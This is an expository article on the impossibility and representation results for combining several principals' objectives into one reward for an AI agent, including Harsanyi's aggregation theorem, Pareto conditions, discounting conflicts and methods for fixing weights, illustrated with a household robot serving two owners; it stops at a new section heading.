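# Combining several principals' objectives into one reward: the impossibility results

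## What it means to give one agent one reward for several principals

Economists and political theorists have long studied preference aggregation, the problem of turning several people's wishes into one ranking of the available options. Designers of artificial agents now face it too, because they usually give an agent one numerical objective, while more than one person has a stake in what it does.

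Alice and Bob own a household robot together. It has an hour of battery left this evening and can cook, clean a room or walk the dog. Alice and Bob rank those jobs differently. They also disagree about whether it will rain, and Alice cares more than Bob does about the state of the house next month. The designer needs a single objective for the robot to maximize, and it is not obvious what that should be.

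An agent's principals are the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, mentions a robot that serves a husband and wife, and sees no reason to assume that the two are equally patient. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider principals that are companies or states as well as individuals, and their agent could be a robot, a corporation or a web-based system.

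One natural way to combine Alice's and Bob's objectives is to score each option for each of them, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. The economist John Harsanyi gave conditions in 1955 under which the combined ranking must have this form. Whether this method can still work when Alice and Bob disagree about facts, or about how much the future matters, depends on what exactly "one objective" means. Defining that takes some vocabulary from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback.

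### The agent's decision problem

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. For the robot, a state might list which rooms are dirty and how much battery remains. One action might be "clean the kitchen", and the transition probabilities might include a 95% chance that this action leaves the kitchen clean. The reward is a number for each step, say 3 for a clean kitchen.

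In an MDP the agent sees the full state, but in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it sees only observations that give it some information about the state. For example, the robot cannot tell whether Bob is asleep, but it can see that the bedroom door is shut. Critch and Russell give each principal a separate POMDP. Alice's and Bob's POMDPs must have the same possible actions for the robot, the same possible observations and the same number of steps, but they may differ on how the world works and how good each outcome is.

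A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after any history (the observations and actions so far). "Clean the kitchen if it is dirty, otherwise recharge" is a policy that depends only on the current state. "Clean whichever room has waited longest" needs memory, unless the state already includes the waiting times. Every ordinary finite MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

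The discount factor is the number by which value shrinks for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and the same reward the day after counts as 8.1. The value of a policy is the average, over everything that might happen, of the discounted sum of rewards:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. A robot that earns a reward of 1 every day forever has a value of 10 to someone whose factor is 0.9 and 2 to someone whose factor is 0.5. Two principals can therefore agree on every daily reward and still value the same policy very differently.

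A Markov reward depends only on the present step, which in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) means the state, the action and the next state. A history-dependent reward may also depend on earlier steps. Suppose Alice tires of repetition, so that soup is worth 5 to her if she had something else yesterday and 1 if she had soup. No Markov reward can give the robot the correct reward for making soup if the state records only what is in the fridge, but one can if the state also records yesterday's dish. Whether a reward can be Markov therefore depends on how the states are defined, and adding a summary of the past to the state (state augmentation) can make a history-dependent reward Markov.

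Designers could in principle let every reward depend on the whole past, but the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with time. With ten possible dishes a night, there are 10³⁰ different menus for a 30-day month. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study Markov rewards, and another is that Markov rewards are the norm in reinforcement learning.

They also proved that some tasks have no Markov reward at all, even with a single principal. One of their cases has two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that take opposite actions in them. For example, suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the bedroom whatever it does, and its owner wants the blinds open in exactly one of the rooms, either one. The value of any policy is the sum of a part earned in the kitchen and a part earned in the bedroom. The two acceptable policies (open-shut and shut-open)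 therefore have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones (open-open and shut-shut), because each total contains every room-and-action pair once. So no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones.

### What each principal wants and believes

Most of the results assume that each principal has an expected-utility preference, which is a ranking of lotteries (outcomes with probabilities attached) that obeys four axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

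Independence is the contentious axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with food. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity means that if you prefer the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is as good to you as the banana.

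A ranking obeys all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose average gives the same ranking. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to construct the utilities. The best fruit, a banana, gets utility 1, and the worst, a coconut, gets utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability *p* at which you would be indifferent between the strawberry and a gamble that gives you a banana with probability *p* and a coconut otherwise. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, does not change the preferences they describe. So "Alice has weight 2 and Bob has weight 1" means nothing until somebody has fixed the units of both scales.

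Real people violate these axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented at length. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms concern how someone states a goal, not how well they pursue it. That is a fair defence of the method, but the theorems still assume principals whose preferences are more orderly than those of real people.

A principal's beliefs are the probabilities he or she gives to events. The prior is the belief held before the agent has observed anything. Suppose a dog walk is worth 10 to both owners if the evening stays dry and 0 if it rains. Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob at 30%, so the walk has an expected utility of 2 for her and 7 for him, although they value each outcome the same. These are ex ante judgments, made before the uncertainty resolves. Ex post, once the weather is known, they agree on what the walk was worth.

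Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the other's prior and still keeps their own. This is a strong assumption, because we would expect Alice to revise her forecast a little after learning Bob's.

### Three Pareto conditions

The Pareto principle, a unanimity condition named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the usual link between the principals' preferences and the agent's. It comes in several strengths, which *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (Mongin, 2005) sets out. Pareto indifference means that if every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the aggregate. Weak Pareto means that if every principal strictly prefers one option, so does the aggregate. Strong Pareto includes Pareto indifference and adds that if no principal prefers the second option and at least one strictly prefers the first, the aggregate strictly prefers the first.

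The table compares four jobs with a baseline, cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 4 to Alice and 4 to Bob. The utilities are invented for illustration.

| Job | Alice | Bob | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the bathroom | 4 | 4 | must tie with kitchen | no requirement | must tie with kitchen |
| Cook dinner | 6 | 5 | no requirement | must beat kitchen | must beat kitchen |
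| Water the plants | 6 | 4 | no requirement | no requirement | must beat kitchen |
| Vacuum during Bob's nap | 7 | 1 | no requirement | no requirement | no requirement |

The principals conflict only in the last row. None of the conditions settles that case directly, but they constrain it when combined with the expected-utility axioms.

Strong Pareto implies the other two conditions, but Pareto indifference and weak Pareto do not imply each other. Even together, they allow an objective that gives someone a negative weight, as in this household version of an example from De Meyer and Mongin (1995), *A note on affine aggregation*. Alice dislikes loud music, so a volume of x has utility −x for her. Bob is indifferent to volume. The robot ranks volumes by x, preferring louder music. Pareto indifference holds because Alice is indifferent only between equal volumes. Weak Pareto holds because it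 applies only when everyone has a strict preference, and Bob never does. Yet the robot ranks volumes in the opposite order from Alice, the only person who cares, and her weight in its objective is −1. Strong Pareto excludes this. Pitis nevertheless deliberately starts from Pareto indifference, because a group might want to give a sociopath's preferences a negative weight.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. This is a property of the robot's behavior rather than of a ranking. In Critch and Russell's definition, each principal judges policies by their own beliefs, so Alice uses her forecast of rain and Bob uses his.

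### Three meanings of "one reward"

The simplest meaning is a weighted sum with fixed weights,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are Alice's and Bob's utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ stay the same in every state and after every history.

"One reward" can also mean a Markov reward on the given states, which is one number per step, computed from what the robot's designer already put in the state, together with a discount factor. Neither this condition nor having fixed weights implies the other. A reward that counts Alice's wishes double in her study and Bob's double in his workshop can be Markov, though its weights change with location. If a fixed-weight sum includes Alice's taste for variety in dinners, it is not Markov when the state omits yesterday's dish.

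In the most permissive sense, one reward means a scalar reward on whole histories. Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward exists whenever a ranking of lotteries over histories obeys the four axioms. The ranking then has a utility u for each history, and the reward for a new step can be defined as the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

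In Alice's dinner example, again with no discounting, suppose a first dinner of soup or curry is worth 5, soup followed by soup is worth 6 in total, and soup followed by curry is worth 10 in total. After soup on the first night, the second night's reward is the increase in total value, which is 1 for soup and 5 for curry. Rewards can always be constructed this way, but doing so may require complete memory of the past.

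To get from there to a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the gap in utility between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. Alice's dinners violate it. Soup and curry are worth 5 each on their own, so the gap is zero. After a soup night, the totals are 6 and 10, a gap of 4, which can't be reached by multiplying zero by any factor.

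Some sensible-sounding instructions can't be expressed as a reward, even one on whole histories. Suppose the designer has the robot maximize Alice's expected utility provided that Bob's does not fall below zero. Job X gives Alice 10 and Bob −1, so the rule forbids it and the robot picks job Y, which gives them 5 and 0. Now suppose each job is replaced with a coin toss between that job and job Z, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 2. Bob's expected utility is positive either way (0.5 with X, 1 with Y), so the robot takes the toss that includes X, which gives Alice 5 on average rather than 2.5. Mixing both jobs with Z has reversed the robot's preference between X and Y, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of rule, a constrained MDP, to show that such objectives fall outside the axioms.

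The impossibility results rule out a fixed-weight sum or a Markov reward on the given states, but they still allow a scalar reward on whole histories. This holds even when the principals disagree about facts, because a history can include how the facts turned out, and the reward can give a principal's objective more weight in the histories that principal thought more likely.

Harsanyi's theorem is a positive result. If the principals and the aggregate all have expected-utility preferences, everyone uses the same probabilities, and Pareto indifference holds, then the aggregate's utility must be a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities, plus a constant.

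When principals assign different probabilities to events, summing their objectives fails even for a single decision. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) proved that if the principals' beliefs and utilities are sufficiently different, an aggregate with one belief and one utility function can satisfy Pareto indifference only through some form of dictatorship. If the principals also share some minimal agreement, the aggregate cannot satisfy strong Pareto.

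Critch and Russell found that when an agent keeps observing and acting, Pareto-optimal policies give more weight over time to the principal whose beliefs better predicted the agent's observations.

Differences in discounting cause a separate problem, even when the principals agree on the facts. Pitis proved that if principals may differ in their discount factors, no aggregate preference defined on the given states can jointly satisfy the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference, two technical conditions, and the requirement that today's plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences. Letting the weights depend on history removes the conflict, but the agent must then remember one extra number per principal.

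## Harsanyi's theorem: when the agent must maximize a fixed weighted sum

Utilitarians recommended adding up people's welfare long before anyone gave a reason for adding. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham didn't defend the summing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare.

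By the 1950s many economists had given up on summing utilities, because they saw no sound way to measure utility or compare it between people. Harsanyi opened his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, with this criticism. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a "social welfare function", which could take any mathematical form that suited its user's ethical judgments, but Harsanyi found that the form is much more restricted.

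### The premises

The theorem is about ranking lotteries. If "cook dinner" and "walk the dog" are options for the household robot, then so is "cook with probability 0.3, otherwise walk the dog". The premises require only that everyone could compare such a lottery with the other options, not that anyone could carry it out.

**Each principal has an expected-utility preference.** Call the expected utility of a lottery V₁ for Alice and V₂ for Bob.

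**The aggregate has an expected-utility preference too.** The robot's own objective, V, must also average over probabilities. Critics have particularly questioned this premise. Many accept the axioms for a person pursuing their own interests, but doubt that a ranking meant to be impartial has to obey them. The next section covers Peter Diamond's objection that the premise leaves no room for fairness in how the agent decides.

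**Everyone uses the same probabilities.** If the robot's plan has a 30% chance of ending in rain, Alice, Bob and the robot all use 30% in their calculations. Pitis notes that the theorem assumes this only implicitly. He suggests that a designer could justify the assumption by applying one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, to every principal's utilities, though the resulting preferences may differ from the ones the principals express. If the principals keep their own conflicting probabilities, the theorem fails.

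**Pareto indifference holds.** Whenever Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot's objective.

From these premises it follows that there are numbers c, w₁ and w₂ such that, for every lottery p,

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p)

With n principals, the formula is V = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, where the weights are constants. When the options are policies in a sequential decision problem, as in Pitis's version, the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. The robot may not count Alice's utility double on weekdays and Bob's double at weekends. It also may not maximize the smaller of the two utilities or the sum of their square roots.

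### A short proof

If Alice values two lotteries equally and Bob does too, then V is the same for both by Pareto indifference. So V depends only on a lottery's pair of values (V₁, V₂), and we can write V = f(V₁, V₂) for some function f.

Now suppose lottery p gives the pair (4, 8) and lottery q gives the pair (8, 2). Toss a fair coin to choose between them. Alice and Bob both average over probabilities, so the toss gives the pair (6, 5). The robot's objective averages over probabilities as well, so f(6, 5) lies exactly halfway between f(4, 8) and f(8, 2). The same reasoning applies to a coin with any bias. For any two pairs u and v and any probability λ,

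f(λu + (1−λ)v) = λf(u) + (1−λ)f(v)

If f has this property, its graph can't curve anywhere. With two principals, the graph is a plane, so f = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The same argument works in higher dimensions for more principals.

The coin toss is the step that requires shared probabilities. If Alice believed that the coin favoured q, she would value the toss at more than 6 and the calculation would fail.

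Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, say that a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof prompted many later authors to publish their own. They do not describe the mistake, but it may be the gap that d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) describe in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi tacitly assumed that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Later authors showed that the theorem holds without this assumption.

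Peitler and Schlag's own proof uses only elementary algebra, and an example with four options shows the idea. The utilities are invented.

| Evening | Alice | Bob | Robot's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Walk the dog | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Recharge | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cook and walk the dog | 7 | 7 | ? |

A fair coin toss between cooking and walking the dog is worth 4 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and so is a fair toss between recharging and doing both jobs. The robot's objective must therefore assign the same value to both tosses. The first is worth 12 to the robot, so the second must be too, which makes the missing number 21.

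The formula has three constants, and setting c = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 matches the first three numbers, which the designer could choose freely. The fourth evening then gets 7 + 2 × 7 = 21, the number that Pareto indifference already required. In the general proof, Peitler and Schlag set aside all options whose utilities depend on the others in this way, fit weights to the rest, and then show that the same weights fit the options they set aside.

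### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign, including the weight of −1 that Alice had in the loud-music example. Stronger unanimity conditions rule out negative weights.

Semistrong Pareto requires that if every principal ranks one option at least as high as another, the aggregate does too. It guarantees that we can choose weights that are all zero or more, while Strong Pareto guarantees that we can make them all positive. Harsanyi had already suggested this strengthening, according to d'Aspremont and Mongin.

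A choice that only one principal cares about shows why. In the earlier table of household jobs, Alice valued watering the plants at 6 and cleaning the kitchen at 4, while Bob valued both at 4. Switching from the kitchen to the plants therefore changes the robot's objective by 2w₁. Semistrong Pareto requires that this change not be negative, so w₁ ≥ 0, and strong Pareto requires it to be positive, so w₁ > 0.

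If every principal has such a pair of options, the weights are also unique once we fix the scales of all the utilities. Otherwise they may not be unique. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical utilities. Then V₁ + V₂, 2V₁ and 3V₁ − V₂ are all the same objective, although Bob's weight is 1 in the first formula, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. This is harmless for a designer because the robot behaves the same way in each case, so Bob is no worse off under the formula that gives him a weight of 0.

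### When the premises hold only roughly

No real designer will satisfy a unanimity condition exactly. Suppose the robot maximizes V₁ + V₂ plus a bonus of up to 1 point for jobs that wear its motors less. It will sometimes choose a job that both Alice and Bob like slightly less than another.

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks how far such an objective can stray from a weighted sum. He loosens Semistrong Pareto so that if every principal ranks x at least as high as y, the aggregate's utility for x may fall below its utility for y by at most ε. He proves that an aggregate meets this condition if and only if some weighted sum with nonnegative weights is within ε/2 of its utility at every option. The bound is ε/2 rather than ε because the error can be centred. In the robot's case, ε is 1, and a bonus between 0 and 1 is always within ½ of the constant ½.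 The same bound holds for a loosened form of Pareto indifference, but then the weights can have any sign.

If unanimity is violated only slightly, the objective is still nearly a weighted sum. But the bound is informative only if ε is small compared with the range of the aggregate's own utilities.

One of Nascimento's examples shows how the result can become uninformative. One principal gives options A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 1, so both are indifferent between B and C. If the aggregate gives the options 0, 0 and 1, B and C are as far apart as its scale allows. Every weighted sum then differs from the aggregate by at least ½ on some option, and a constant does as well as the best weighted sum. If the aggregate gives them 0, 0.8 and 1 instead, some weighted sum is within 0.1 of it on every option.

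Nascimento keeps the expected-utility axioms exact for everyone, the aggregate included. His result therefore offers no protection if Alice's own preferences violate independence.

The completeness premise may also fail, because Alice may not know whether she prefers a clean kitchen or a quiet evening. Economists can describe such a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. She ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does, and she reserves judgment when the functions disagree. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study what happens when all the principals and the aggregate have preferences of this kind.

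The economists Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had shown in 2015 that under the usual Pareto condition each of the aggregate's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each principal's set. However, the aggregate may then leave out many of the possible combinations. Kurata and Nakamura add a mirror-image condition: if no principal thinks x at least as good as y, the aggregate must not think so either. This holds exactly when every combination of the principals' utility functions appears in the aggregate's set as some weighted sum. (They assume there are at least two outcomes that all the functions of all the principals rank the same way.)

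Harsanyi's conclusion still holds in this setting, but it now applies to a family of weighted sums. A robot that needs one number to maximize would have to pick one of these sums, and unanimity is no basis for choosing among them.

### Decisions over time

Harsanyi's theorem also covers an agent that acts repeatedly, because a policy gives each principal a lottery over histories. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the transition probabilities and have the same discount factor γ, and that each has a Markov reward, R₁ for Alice and R₂ for Bob. The combined value of a policy π is

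w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) = w₁E[ Σₜ γᵗR₁(sₜ, aₜ) ] + w₂E[ Σₜ γᵗR₂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Both averages run over the same histories with the same probabilities, so we can merge them. Both sums multiply the reward at step t by the same γᵗ, so we can take that factor outside:

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ( w₁R₁(sₜ, aₜ) + w₂R₂(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. This reward is Markov, so the designer does not have to add anything to the state. The constant c does not affect which policy is optimal, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount.

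In a small example, cleaning the kitchen gives Alice a reward of 4 and Bob 1, and walking the dog gives Alice 1 and Bob 3. The discount factor is 0.9, and the weights are 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob, so the combined reward is 6 for cleaning and 7 for walking. A plan to clean today and walk the dog tomorrow is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 to Alice and 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to Bob, and the weighted sum is 4.9 + 2 × 3.7 = 12.3. Discounting the combined rewards gives the same total, 6 + 0.9 × 7 = 12.3.

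Because the combined problem is an ordinary MDP, the robot needs no memory to act optimally, and standard learning algorithms work without modification. The robot also has no reason to abandon its plan later, because the rest of the plan is still valued at w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with the same weights. If the robot sees only observations of the state, the calculation still works as long as Alice and Bob also agree on how likely each observation is. It also works when the discount factor varies with the state and action, as Pitis allows, if both principals share it.

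If the two discount factors differ, we can't take a common γᵗ outside the sum. With factors of 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, Alice's influence relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.8 with each step of delay. Pitis complains that reinforcement learning researchers who merge several MDPs into one have assumed equal discount factors without justification, and much of the later trouble comes from that assumption.

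### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose the robot can devote the evening to Alice, devote it to Bob, or compromise. The utilities, with Alice's first, are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). Let Alice's weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. Devoting the evening to Alice then scores 10w, devoting it to Bob scores 10(1 − w), and the compromise scores 6 whatever w is.

The compromise scores highest when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. It ties with Bob's evening at 0.4 and with Alice's at 0.6. Above 0.6, the robot devotes the evening to Alice.

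A weaker compromise may not be chosen at any w. If it gave Alice and Bob 4 each, it would score higher than Alice's evening only if w were below 0.4, and higher than Bob's only if w were above 0.6, so no w would make it the best option. A coin toss between the two one-sided evenings would be better for both, since it is worth 5 to each.

Now multiply all of Alice's utilities by 2. As the previous section explained, this does not change the preferences they describe.

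| Evening | Original utilities | Score at equal weights | After doubling Alice's | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Alice | 10, 0 | 5 | 20, 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6, 6 | 6 | 12, 6 | 9 |
| For Bob | 0, 10 | 5 | 0, 10 | 5 |

The robot now devotes the evening to Alice, though nobody's preferences have changed. To undo the effect, the designer must halve Alice's weight relative to Bob's. With weights of ⅓ for Alice and ⅔ for Bob, the compromise wins again, scoring 8 against about 6.7 for each of the other two options. On the new scale, it wins for any weight on Alice between 0.25 and about 0.43.

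Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist, but it does not determine which weights the designer should use. Greaves notes that we can even write any objective that satisfies Strong Pareto as an unweighted sum by rescaling each person's utility.

The economist Amartya Sen took this further, in an objection that d'Aspremont and Mongin report. He argued that if the weights have to change whenever the utility functions do, the theorem's formula isn't a utilitarian rule, because a utilitarian sets the weights in advance.

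D'Aspremont and Mongin answer him by keeping Alice's and Bob's preferences fixed but letting the aggregate ranking vary with the utility functions that represent those preferences. Doubling Alice's utilities can then mean that the evening matters twice as much to her. They also require the ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities of those options. Given these conditions and the expected-utility axioms, the same weights apply to every choice of utility functions. If swapping Alice's utilities with Bob's also leaves the ranking unchanged, the weights are equal.

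This result answers Sen's formal point, but a designer still has to decide which numbers to enter for Alice. In this framework, the agent chooses the compromise if the designer enters 10, 6 and 0, but the evening for Alice if the designer enters 20, 12 and 0. Her choices between lotteries can't show which numbers are right, because they fit both.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised another objection, which concerns each principal separately and so would apply even if there were an agreed way to compare Alice with Bob. Harsanyi wanted the theorem to justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. But the theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers constructed from people's choices between lotteries. Sen and Weymark saw no reason to think these numbers measure well-being.

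In the example above, the compromise has a utility of 6 for Alice because she is indifferent between it and a 60% chance of having the evening to herself. Perhaps the compromise is quite good for her, or perhaps it is rather poor and she would accept it only because she hates taking risks. Suppose her well-being is 10 when the evening is hers, 0 when it is Bob's and only 3.6 in the compromise, and Bob's is 10 when the evening is his, 0 when it is hers and 3.6 in the compromise. Total well-being is then 10 in either one-sided evening and 7.2 in the compromise, so a utilitarian would choose one of the one-sided evenings. The theorem's sum, with equal weights, is 12 for the compromise and 10 for either one-sided evening, so an agent maximizing it would choose the compromise.

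In this case each person's utility is 10 × √(well-being ÷ 10). Well-being and utility rank all sure outcomes in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. The theorem's mathematics allows this. As Pitis observes, applying an increasing function to a principal's values preserves their ranking of sure outcomes, but in general only one of the two sets of numbers will also rank lotteries correctly when averaged. Harsanyi's theorem concerns that set, and whether the other could be the true measure of well-being is a separate question.

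In a 1977 reply quoted by Greaves, Harsanyi argued that if individuals and policymakers both followed the rationality axioms, Sen would agree to choose policies by maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, yet would refuse to call those utilities a measure of welfare. Harsanyi called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined a critic asking where welfare numbers other than these utilities come from, if not from choices, and answered that they come from introspection about how well off people are.

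Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point, but with good reason. She compares the argument to asking whether a cubic box twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. "Twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Everyone can agree on which of two boxes is bigger even if there is no fact about what "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively suggests that "well-being" was like this before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better, but the word's meaning did not determine how much better. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose utilities as the scale. Similarly, physicists after Einstein had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass", since the old usage did not distinguish between them.

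Greaves's case depends on whether anybody can supply a rival scale, and she finds only a few attempts. One is to count the smallest distinguishable steps in happiness, which assumes that happiness comes in discrete steps. Another is to wait for neuroscience to identify the physical basis of happiness and then use the natural units of that basis. A third is to measure the components of a life, such as health and education, separately, but this works only if the value of one component doesn't depend on the others. None of these is ready to use, which supports Greaves, though the lack of a good measure today doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

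If well-being has a determinate scale that differs from utility, the consequences for Harsanyi are worse than Sen's complaint suggests. Greaves points out that Harsanyi's theorems would then prove even weighted utilitarianism false, given their premises, because the agent's objective would be a weighted sum of utilities and so could not be a weighted sum of well-being.

The dispute matters less to the designer of a household robot. Given Alice's and Bob's preferences over lotteries, the theorem constrains how the robot may choose, whatever we call the numbers. The objection does matter if the designer claims that the robot maximizes the household's total welfare. It also matters when the designer sets the weights, because most arguments for particular weights appeal to how much the principals stand to gain or lose.

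### Ways of fixing the weights

A simple method is to rescale each principal's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then add the results with equal weights. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. In the evening example, Alice's utilities become 1, 0.6 and 0 whether we start from 10, 6 and 0 or from 20, 12 and 0. The compromise scores 1.2 and the other options score 1 each, so the robot chooses the compromise in both cases.

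The result now depends on which options are in the set. Suppose that the robot can also practise the drums at midnight, which has a utility of −30 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Alice's range now runs from −30 to 10, so on the new scale her own evening is worth 1, the compromise 0.9 and Bob's evening 0.75. Bob's values for these are still 0, 0.6 and 1. The totals are 1 for Alice's evening, 1.5 for the compromise and 1.75 for Bob's evening, so the robot now chooses Bob's evening because of an added option that it would never choose.

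Peitler and Schlag analyse this dependence on context, starting from two conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The first is that the ranking of options on the menu must ignore people's preferences about options off the menu. The second is that removing an option from the menu must not change how the rest compare. These two conditions conflict with the expected-utility axioms, Strong Pareto and equal treatment of all individuals. Peitler and Schlag show that slightly weakening either condition removes the conflict and leaves exactly one rule, provided there are at least 2n + 4 alternatives for n people.

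If the designer weakens the condition about removing options, the rule sets each person's 0 and 1 by the options on the menu. If the designer weakens the condition about options off the menu, the rule sets them by all the alternatives that could conceivably arise, available or not. Under this second rule, Alice's weight is permanently low, whether or not the drums are available tonight, as long as midnight drumming counts as conceivable.

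Peitler and Schlag use an example to show why unavailable options might matter. Under the first option, four children get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but a fifth child dies of an illness that the second option would have cured. From each child's ranking of the two options, we learn only that four prefer the first. Once we place each child's utilities on a scale that includes the possibility of that child's own death, the extra toy is worth almost nothing.

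Peitler and Schlag also apply the rule to a monopolist who sells to students and adults. If the firm can charge different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35; otherwise both pay $30. Economists usually add up consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The total is $82,500 with the single price and $71,250 with separate prices. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's surplus by the most it could have received, the surplus at a price equal to the production cost, which is zero here. Moving from separate prices to a single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' score from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices score higher overall if the two groups are the same size, but the single price scores higher if students make up less than about 29% of buyers.

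Neither choice of context is neutral. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu for bargaining situations and the full set of conceivable alternatives for public policy. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each decision could justify almost any choice. The warning also applies to a robot's designer, who would have to choose the set of alternatives once and keep to it.

Harsanyi gave his own answer in a second theorem, about an impartial observer. The observer must choose how the household will spend the evening without knowing whether they will be Alice or Bob, and thinks each equally likely. If the observer obeys the expected-utility axioms, they will maximize half of Alice's utility plus half of Bob's. With n people, each weight is 1/n. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, but he held that people behind such a veil of ignorance would choose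 the option whose worst position is best. If the compromise is worth only 4 to each person, Harsanyi's observer rejects it because either one-sided evening has an average of 5. Rawls's rule selects it because its worst position is worth 4, compared with 0 for a one-sided evening.

The observer weights everyone equally, but only by assuming that different people's welfare can be compared. To say that being Alice on her favourite evening is as good as being Bob on his, the observer has to put both lives on one scale. If that scale gives Alice 20, 12 and 0 for the three evenings and Bob 0, 6 and 10, the averages are 10, 9 and 5, and the observer chooses Alice's favourite. A weighted sum needs only comparisons of gains and losses, whereas Rawls's rule needs to know who is worse off. Alice's and Bob's preferences over their household's evenings supply neither comparison.

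Bargaining theory avoids comparisons between people. It models what Alice and Bob would agree on, given what each gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains over what they get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives both the same fraction of the most each could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Suppose that disagreement leaves Alice and Bob with 0 each. Both solutions select the compromise at (6, 6), and still select it at (12, 6) after we double Alice's utilities, because this doubles every product and leaves the fractions unchanged.

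However, neither solution ranks options as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Peitler and Schlag prove this with only two options, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). By symmetry, both solutions select a fair coin toss between them, worth ½ to each person, and reject both options. But under the independence axiom, a coin toss between two options is never strictly better than both. So no expected-utility preference makes the same choices as these bargaining solutions.

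The designer could still use bargaining once, at the outset, to set the weights, and a weighted sum afterwards. Weighting each person by 1 divided by their gain under Nash's solution makes that solution maximize the sum. In the evening example, the weights are ⅙ and ⅙ on the original scale and ¹⁄₁₂ and ⅙ on the doubled one, and the compromise has the highest score, 2, both times. With only the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are equal, and the sum is the same for giving Alice the evening, giving it to Bob, or tossing a coin. The robot may toss the coin, but its objective doesn't rank that above choosing Alice.

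## Fairness among principals and rewards that must remember who got what

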